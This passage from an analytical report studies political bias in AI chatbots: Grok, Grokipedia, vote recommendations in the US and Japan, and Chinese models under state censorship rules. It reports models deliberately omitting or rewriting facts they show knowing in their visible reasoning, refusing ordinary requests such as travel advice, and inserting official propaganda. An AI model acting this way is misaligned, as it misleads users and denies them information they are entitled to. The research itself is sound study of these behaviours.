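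Before-and-after tests of Grok don't show that xAI intended every change. Timoneda points out that outsiders can't tell a deliberate shift from a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 may also differ in their pretraining, so comparing them doesn't identify which stage of training caused the changes. He can't extend the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

Grok 4.3 differs from its rivals on only some issues. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and reports that both leaned substantially towards Ukraine in the war with Russia. When users asked for help with writing, Grok complied considerably more with requests for text favouring the United States and Israel. The test did not include an earlier version of Grok, so it cannot show whether this behaviour was new.

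### An encyclopedia written by Grok

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, and presented it as less biased than Wikipedia. Other AI systems had cited its articles about 356,000 times by March 2026. Comparing its articles with Wikipedia's shows how Grok writes about politicians when no user has asked a question or revealed a political identity, though this isn't a before-and-after test.

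*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), an early study, found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's entries on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal also gave more prominence to alleged controversies. Both politicians are on the left, but these two entries can't establish a pattern because they were chosen for how much they differed from Wikipedia's.

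Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tested for one with 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They asked four AI models to rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models called 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. This table shows how often each one called an article neutral:

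| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grok's gap was the smallest, at 62 articles out of 1,394, but still larger than chance would usually produce. The judges disagreed widely about how slanted an article must be to count as biased, and nobody has yet compared their ratings with human ones. The definition of neutrality in their instructions also came largely from Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the labels stayed the same, so it probably isn't the main reason Grokipedia was rated less neutral.

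To find out whom the articles favoured, Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician with experts' ratings of their party on nine ideological scales. On Grokipedia, a politician's rating was 0.22 points more favourable if their party was one standard deviation further right on economics and the other eight scales stayed the same. Support for gay and transgender equality lowered the rating by about 0.10 on Grokipedia but raised it by about 0.08 on Wikipedia. These differences are small on a scale from −2 to +2. But a politician's ideology made much more difference on Grokipedia, where the nine scales together explained 22% of the variation in ratings, than on Wikipedia, where they explained only 6%.

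*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) reached a partly different conclusion about American politicians. Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate from each sentence how likely the writer was to support conservatives or liberals, and took the difference as the article's lean. For Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, the lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia. In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia, by 0.126 on average, while Democratic biographies barely differed.

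For politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared this shift with a score based on their votes, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives:

shift to the right on Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A Republican with a score of +0.5 would have a Grokipedia biography about 0.18 further right than the Wikipedia one, and a Democrat with a score of −0.5 would have one about 0.05 further left. The shift would be zero at a score of about −0.3, which is why Democrats on average showed no change. Koch and Posztos say that Grokipedia widens the gap between left and right rather than favouring a party, perhaps because Grok describes politicians much as their supporters would. Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee showed no significant extra shift.

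The stretching is lopsided, though, since it moves politicians who are equally far from the centre of the voting scale by very different amounts. And if Grok simply wrote in the voice of each politician's supporters, left-wing politicians should get favourable articles too, yet Vlahos and colleagues found that those on the economic right did better. The methods differ enough to explain some of this. Koch and Posztos's classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing that politician's views, so it might count a longer account of a conservative's voting record as support for conservatives.

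Neither study shows whether Grokipedia's slant came from Grok's training or from the instructions xAI used to generate the articles, and Vlahos and colleagues leave the question open. Koch and Posztos add that other companies' models might write the same biographies in the same way. Nobody has tested this, so it isn't clear how much of the slant is due to Grokipedia's developer.

### Grok's fact-checks on X

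Users on X often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. These posts are a useful test for political bias, because a company could make its chatbot protect one party by judging that party's false claims leniently. Grok is often the only check that readers see. In *Fact-check?* (2026), only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about displayed a Community Note, a correction written by users through X's own system.

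For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI search service, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

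This result shows that xAI's efforts hadn't given Grok a general tendency to clear Republican accounts, but it doesn't show that Grok was biased against Republicans. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters found the same difference, so the Republican-leaning posts may have contained more false claims. The posts also weren't a random sample, since users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Because the result pools eight months of requests, it can't show whether the instructions of July 2025 made Grok more lenient for a time.

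Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

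That fits the newspaper's finding that Grok behaved differently without its public instructions. But Renault and colleagues measured accuracy rather than political direction, and the bot also differs from the programming interface in what it reads on X and how short its replies must be. The gap therefore can't be attributed to political instructions alone.

### How long the changes lasted

Changes to the system prompt shifted Grok's answers quickly but briefly. In July 2025 the answers moved right, then sharply left after the antisemitic posts, then right again, within about a week. The version for businesses, which lacked the instructions, answered much like competing chatbots. The best-documented shift of 2025 on government and the economy therefore depended on text that xAI could delete at any time.

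A shift in the weights lasts at least as long as people use that version, but it may not carry over to the next. The only comparison of several recent releases comes from a systems engineer in Denmark who calls himself Zapador and gives each model the Political Compass test at least five times. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports that Grok 4.3 was the furthest right of the three Grok versions he tested, followed by Grok 4.5 and then Grok 4.6, which was closest to the centre line. If the results are accurate, Grok had lost some of its rightward shift by August 2026. This is weak evidence, because Political Compass scores change easily for reasons unrelated to politics.

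Grokipedia's slant has been the most stable so far. Koch and Posztos repeated their measurements in November 2026, after xAI had apparently rewritten part of the encyclopedia in March. The average shift for the same Republicans was 0.125, almost exactly what it had been in February. This may be weak evidence about Grok's current weights, because a published article keeps its slant until someone rewrites it.

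## Vote recommendations with web search on and off

The before-and-after tests of Grok do not show how much of its slant comes from web search. Asking the same questions with search switched off is a more direct test, and researchers tried it shortly before the American elections of 3 November 2026. With search on, Grok and one of OpenAI's models had recommended opposite parties in almost every race.

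### Nearly 500 American races

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on races for Congress and state governor, using the API with each company's own search tool switched on. The prompt named a race but not its candidates, so the models had to find out who was running. It asked whom to vote for, required a single name and ended with "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

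Among answers that chose a major-party candidate, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts behind these percentages. Convovo ran the test on 21 October and asked about each of 479 races three times. The last two columns of this table show a small follow-up without search and count races instead of answers.

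| Recommendation | GPT, search on | Grok, search on | GPT, search off | Grok, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 | 24 | 3 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 13 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined | 313 | 375 | 5 | 27 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 | 30 | 30 |

Even with search on, GPT declined to recommend a candidate more than a fifth of the time, and Grok about a quarter of the time. As a share of all responses, including refusals, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%.

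GPT and Grok chose the same candidate in under 10% of races. This adds little to the party percentages, because two models that picked Democrats 97% and 8% of the time, whatever the race, would agree about 10% of the time. The results from safe seats are more informative because they show that the models weren't just recommending likely winners. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

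The percentages show how consistently a model prefers one party, but they are a poor measure of how strongly. A model that rated every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49 would recommend the Democrat every time. This could help explain why Grok 4.7 almost always recommended Republicans, while Grok 4.3 gave almost as many right-leaning answers as left-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test in June. A small shift to the right between the two versions might be enough to produce that difference.

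In November 2025, however, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) reported that Grok recommended voting Democrat when given sample ballots. This report is anecdotal and concerns an earlier version of Grok, and the ballots gave the model information that Convovo's first prompt left out.

### What the models looked up

Grok often cited nonpartisan election sites such as Ballotpedia, OpenSecrets and VoteSmart. It also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The technology news site TechCrunch, cited by IBTimes UK, reported that OpenAI has content partnerships with the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Such deals could affect which political sources a chatbot uses, even if they were not made for political reasons.

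The models also searched for different issues. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. The user hadn't mentioned any of these issues, so the models selected them. Democrats tend to campaign on the issues that GPT searched for, and Republicans on most of those that Grok searched for. Even if both comparisons were fair, comparing two candidates only on abortion could easily favour a different candidate than comparing them only on immigration.

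Parikh found that GPT searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican opponent. Grok was more likely to search for both. Although Grok's research was more balanced in this respect, its recommendations were almost as one-sided as GPT's. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as accusations of sexual harassment or Nazi sympathies, so what it found about the candidates seems to have affected its recommendations somewhat.

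### With search off

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh tested 30 races with web search off, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already" and that its preference is in the weights, while Grok's result depends on its search terms and sources.

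His conclusion about GPT is well supported. Without search, 24 of the 25 candidates GPT chose were Democrats, and search results could not have caused that. The proportion was almost the same with search. But the test doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training produced the preference.

The evidence about Grok is weaker because Grok mostly stopped answering when search was off, so the test can't show which party it would have favoured. Its weights may contain no partisan preference, in which case the conservative sources supplied one. Or the weights may mildly favour Republicans, and search may only make Grok willing to answer by giving it material to cite. The three Democratic picks count slightly against the second explanation, but a model with no party preference would pick the same party three times in a row a quarter of the time.

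Convovo later repeated the search-off test on all 479 races, which resolves the concern about the small sample but not the one about refusals. 林 reports that Grok declined all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. Convovo also listed the candidates' parties with their names in this run, so both the sample and the prompt changed. The party labels could have made GPT's task easier, since a model that prefers Democrats can use the label to choose one without knowing anything about the candidate.

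Switching search off also removes several steps at once. The model writes the search terms, the search tool returns pages, and the model relies on some pages more than others. The focus on immigration and crime in Grok's first search terms must have come from its weights or its instructions, because it had not yet read any pages. Some of the slant may therefore start in the model, even if search determines Grok's recommendations. Swapping the pages that Grok and GPT found would help separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the model reading them.

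### Text that the researchers couldn't read

Convovo added no system prompt of its own. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), which the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is roughly 900 English words. They might only be instructions for using the search tool, or they might include instructions about which sources to trust.

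The second possibility is realistic because xAI's published prompts from July 2025 told Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased. Such an instruction mentions neither party, but it could lead Grok to a conservative voter guide. The system prompt would then have caused the Republican recommendations through its effect on web search. Searches can also take a political direction without such an instruction, as when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

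If xAI also added hidden text to Timoneda's requests, and changed it between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, some of the difference he found between the two models might come from that text rather than their weights. xAI didn't comment on Convovo's study before TechCrunch's deadline.

### Do voters see these recommendations?

The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined when the researchers asked them the same question directly. In response to the study, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Convovo had tested a developer tool with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that this doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The company added that it designs ChatGPT for objective political conversations.

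The reply describes the app fairly and is a good reason not to say that ChatGPT tells 97% of users to vote Democrat. It doesn't explain why GPT's picks went to one party. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override neutrality, so naming a candidate may have been acceptable, but Convovo didn't ask for a Democrat in its prompt. Products that other businesses build on the programming interface may also lack the app's safeguards.

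Parikh says simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. He expects the same preferences to appear in more general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those, or about 3% of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote.

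NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration in the Senate race, it listed several of the Republican incumbent's positions. It had found less about her Democratic opponent, and said it had avoided assigning that candidate generic positions. That was a reasonable way to handle missing information, but Johnson learned more about one candidate than the other. Unequal sources can cause this imbalance even when the model has no preference.

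### Japan's election of February 2026

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) attributes a surprising result in Japan largely to unequal sources. The study covers the part of the lower house election in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate. It tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, two of which were the same Grok model with different search tools.

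Each prompt, written in Japanese, described an invented voter by gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most prompts also gave the voter a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The model had to search for current information and recommend one of 11 parties. Miyazaki and Hall ran the prompts daily during the last week of the campaign and collected 36,300 observations.

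The voter's policy views affected recommendations far more than anything else. On the issues with the largest effects, they changed the chance of a recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most about seven. Support for amending Japan's pacifist constitution pushed recommendations towards the governing conservative Liberal Democrats. Many left-leaning opinions pushed them towards the Communist Party, as this table shows. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with voters who gave no opinion.

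| Left-leaning opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast, web | Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution as it is | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Spend on welfare instead of defence | +58 | +66 | +70 | +74 | +87 |
| End the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

xAI's model was the most likely of all to send opponents of constitutional change to the Communists. Here Grok followed the voter's opinion, whereas Convovo's prompts gave it no opinion to follow. The closest equivalent in Japan is the set of voters who gave no policy view. For them, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 41% to 50% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini declined in more than half of cases. The partisan split between xAI's and OpenAI's models in the American study had no clear counterpart in Japan, though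 the Japanese study used earlier versions.

### How much did Japanese web sources matter?

Agreement on policy can't explain why the models chose the Communists over other left-wing parties. On every issue where the Communists lean left, at least one other party takes the same position, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa. Miyazaki and Hall point instead to the sources available online. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers, while the Communist Party's website is fully open and includes its newspaper, Akahata, which looks much like other news sites. The party's site was the second most cited for GPT-5 Mini and for Grok with web search alone.

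Their data also contain evidence against this explanation. National newspapers were the main source in 48% of the answers from Grok with web search alone, so that model could clearly find independent reporting, yet it recommended the Communists very often. The models also rarely recommended the party to voters who wanted a consumption tax cut, even though it wants to cut the tax permanently or abolish it and its website is just as open on that subject. Five other parties have the same tax policy, so an open website seems to matter less when voters have many parties to choose from.

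The most direct check came in March 2026, when Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test with search on and off. Without search, left-leaning opinions still pushed all four of the original models towards the Communists. The effect weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly for GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Three newer models barely changed:

| Model | Shift to the Communists, search on | Search off |
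|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 points | +60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 points | +40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 points | +42 points |

With search off, a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined to answer 96 of its 100 prompts. Live search can't be the main cause for the three models in the table, whatever its role for the others.

Among the newer models, Grok 4.20 was more likely to recommend the Liberal Democrats to right-leaning voters than to left-leaning ones, by 38 points with search on and 50 points with it off. Search appears to reverse the effect of right-leaning opinions when the comparison is with voters who had no opinion. Right-leaning voters were then 33 points less likely to get the recommendation with search on and 29 points more likely with it off. But only four of the 100 prompts in each condition described a voter with no opinion, so the baseline for each figure depends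 on four answers.

The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast used the same model, but only one also searched X, so comparing them gives a cleaner test of that source's effect. Adding X lowered the Liberal Democrats' share of recommendations by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised that of Reiwa, a smaller radical-left party, by 1.9. Overall, the recommendations moved slightly to the left. Grok's frequent use of X in the American study therefore doesn't by itself explain its Republican recommendations, since a source's effect depends on who writes there about a particular election.

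The Communist Party's open website may have influenced even the models that recommended the party without search. Pages that a search tool can read easily are usually easy to collect for pretraining too. Miyazaki and Hall didn't test this, but any such influence would have entered the models' weights long before the election, so switching off search would not remove it.

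## Chinese models under state content requirements

xAI decided for itself to push Grok to the right. Chinese developers have less choice, because the state limits what their chatbots may say about politics. Their models are a second test of how far a deliberate effort can move a chatbot, and this time outsiders can read many of the instructions.

### What the state requires

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity.

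Before launch, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Chinese government exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final version. According to The Decoder, the draft required results in every case, while the final version calls for effective measures and drops the fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Companies that break the rules can still face penalties under other laws, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

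Two technical documents quantify these principles. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks and classes eight of them as violations of core socialist values. Three of the eight are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The other five include terrorism, pornography and false information. The remaining 23 risks concern matters such as discrimination, copyright and privacy.

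The Chinese government justifies the Interim Measures, in Article 1, as a way to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. The 2025 standard adds that generative AI has created many new risks, which make a common baseline urgent. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so some developers helped write the tests they must pass. They may still disagree with some of the political requirements.

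Georgetown University's translators of the 2024 document note that many countries recognise some of these risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, but that the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its tightly censored internet. The official case is weakest on those political subjects, because the texts treat harm to the national image as a security risk without explaining how an accurate answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre would endanger anyone.

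### How companies comply

A company must check a sample of training text from each source, such as a website, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter the text it keeps. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, this ban would exclude Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015. The training-data chapter of the 2025 standard doesn't repeat the ban. It allows foreign text if the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic text, but sets no ratio, so Chinese models can still learn a great deal from the English-language web.

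The company then tests the model. The 2025 standard sets out three tests:

| Test | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

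The first test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. It has to change the weights, and the standard suggests doing this by training on specially labelled safety examples.

The third test keeps companies from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. Its question bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that declined all such questions would fail, so the developer also needs to teach it acceptable answers. The tests therefore encourage refusals on some questions and the official line on others.

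Under the published minimums, a model could fail every political question in the first test and still score about 92.5%. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the three political risks, or 150 in total, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 75 of them. The refusal test is stricter because a model may wrongly answer only 15 of the 300 sampled questions, and about 36 of those 300 would be political if the bank had the minimum of 20 questions for each political risk.

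Regulators also check models themselves, so companies can't count on such gaps. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited Chinese models, focusing strongly on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. According to the CAC, during its campaign from April to July 2025 the companies Baichuan and 360 made changes: Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, reports that companies had registered 611 AI services and 306 apps by November 2025. The translators of the 2025 standard still doubt that regulators can enforce its more demanding parts while companies release new models so quickly.

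Companies must also scan users' messages in real time with keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. The recommended keyword library has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly.

### Refusals and wrong answers

A model can avoid a sensitive subject by refusing to answer, leaving out the sensitive part, giving the government's position, or giving false information. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing. The other three can look like ordinary answers, so a person who doesn't know the subject may not notice them.

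Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese, and the other five were OpenAI models or versions of Meta's Llama 2. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked most models the full set of questions 100 times, in random order.

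When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The questions were chosen largely because China censors their subjects, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a Chinese chatbot refuses in ordinary use.

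Some refusals involved ordinary topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which lacked the key facts of a correct one. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, while the American models they scored ranged from 6% to 10%. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM were both at about 8%, within the American range. Baichuan's figure may understate its inaccuracy, because 60% of its responses were refusals. If the 8% is a share of all responses, about a fifth of the questions the model did answer got a completely inaccurate reply.

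The inaccurate answers included three of the four behaviours. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model omitted the main fact, the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and gave the official line that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, on the grounds that no official information in China described him as one. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

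The claim about Liu is false, but no Chinese official would want a chatbot to say it. More likely, the model had seen little about Liu, perhaps because of filtering, and made something up. Pan and Xu acknowledge that an inaccurate answer can come from blocking or from gaps in a model's knowledge. DeepSeek's 22% therefore can't be read as a rate of deliberate falsehoods, and it also includes omissions.

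DeepSeek's visible reasoning is better evidence of deliberate omission. A 2025 study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, as summarised by CEIAS, compared that reasoning with the final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model rewrote them or left them out of the answer, so in those cases it clearly had the information.

### Are the rules responsible?

Training on more Chinese text, which Chinese companies might do even without state rules, can't explain most of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu asked the same questions in Chinese and English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

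They also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or on which the government publicises its own position. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models refused so often because they were technically weaker or because their customers wanted different things, the gap should have remained. The pattern is easier to explain if developers targeted particular subjects.

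ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and Pan and Xu used a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. This is slight evidence that the rules increased refusals, but one early model can't establish their effect. ChatGLM also came out of a university, so its makers may have had different priorities.

The study is observational, as Pan and Xu stress, but it shows that the Chinese models had something in common that the American ones lacked, and that it mattered most on subjects the state cares about. Published rules also require this behaviour, and a regulator reports that it has made companies change their systems. Together, this evidence makes a fairly strong case for a developer effect that many companies share because of the law.

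### The American government's tests

The best-known official audit is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) adds that the questions were politically sensitive. The ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since rates of 4% and 1% would give the same ratio as 40% and 10%.

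In a second evaluation, in December 2025, CAISI calculated the average share of the party's talking points that a model agreed with when asked about them. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was level with that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores aren't comparable with the September ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

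CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and its announcements openly reflect that rivalry. In the September release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, the work followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives. CAISI decided which narratives to test and which counted as misleading, and it has no equivalent score for how often American models repeat US government positions.

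These interests are a reason to be more cautious about the size of the results than about their direction. Pan and Xu, who don't work for the government, also found large differences on politically sensitive questions, and China's own standards call for much of the behavior CAISI measured.

An opinion piece in Just Security overstates CAISI's published results. It says CAISI has found that alignment with the party is deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But Kimi was newer than R1-0528 and no more aligned in Chinese, and CAISI called Kimi relatively uncensored in English. Neither CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes political results, so those reports can't show whether the newest models follow the party more closely than older ones.

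### Questions about other countries

Most audits of Chinese models use questions about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and sovereignty disputes. Claude scored every answer from 0 to 3, based on how far irrelevant content about China had displaced content about the country in question. A score of 2 or 3 counted as a significant insertion.

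When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 first discussed Australia, then described what China does "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". DeepSeek V3.2 gave similar answers about human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States. According to CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service had already reported similar behavior. When asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek gave a vague answer and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

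In the English test, 551 of 5,760 answers (just under 10%) contained a significant insertion. The subject of the question affected this rate much more than the country did. Answers about cuisine, geography, education and most economic topics had no significant insertions for any country, whether friendly to China or not. On political opposition, 69% of Kimi's answers had a significant insertion, compared with 19% of DeepSeek's.

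This table shows the share of answers with a significant insertion. The first two columns cover the ten most affected topics and leave out Taiwan as a country. The last column covers all 40 questions about Taiwan, including those about food and geography.

| Model | Ten topics, English | Ten topics, Mandarin | All questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
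| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

Qwen rarely inserted official content on the ten topics, but almost always did when asked about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. General sympathy with the Chinese government wouldn't produce such a sharp difference, but specific training on Taiwan probably would. Harm to national unity is one of the risks listed in the standards.

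CEIAS thinks the answers about other countries are a side effect of the rules. Training a model to handle questions about human rights in China carefully may make it react to the words "human rights" wherever they appear. The standard's limit on unnecessary refusals wouldn't catch this, because the model does answer, and because companies probably write most of the harmless test questions themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the four models faced the same rules and behaved very differently, so each company's methods matter too.

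The exact percentages are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used a single AI model to score the answers. It also didn't test a Western model, which would have shown how much content about China appears in Mandarin answers regardless of where the model was developed.

### Chinese and English prompts

The audits differ on how much the language of the prompt matters. Pan and Xu found a modest effect on refusals. CAISI's score for Kimi was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. On the ten CEIAS topics, the average rate of significant insertions rose from 24% in English to 59% in Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found almost no effect. Questions in English, French and Japanese led to the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin.

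The studies may disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. A model that has learned to refuse questions about dissidents could recognise the subject in any language. The official line uses set phrases, such as "win-win cooperation", that are far more common in Chinese text, so a Chinese prompt may bring them out more easily. The effect of language also differs by developer. GLM-5 went from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen didn't change.

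Some of the effect of prompting in Chinese isn't specific to Chinese companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports on research, including a paper in *Nature*, that found content from China's controlled media in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. American developers also train on Chinese web text, and Fortune concludes that China's information controls may affect their models too, though the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. In the three-part model, this influence belongs to the shared component.

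### The app and the downloaded model

Comparing a company's app with the downloaded model helps to separate restrictions in the service from those in the weights.

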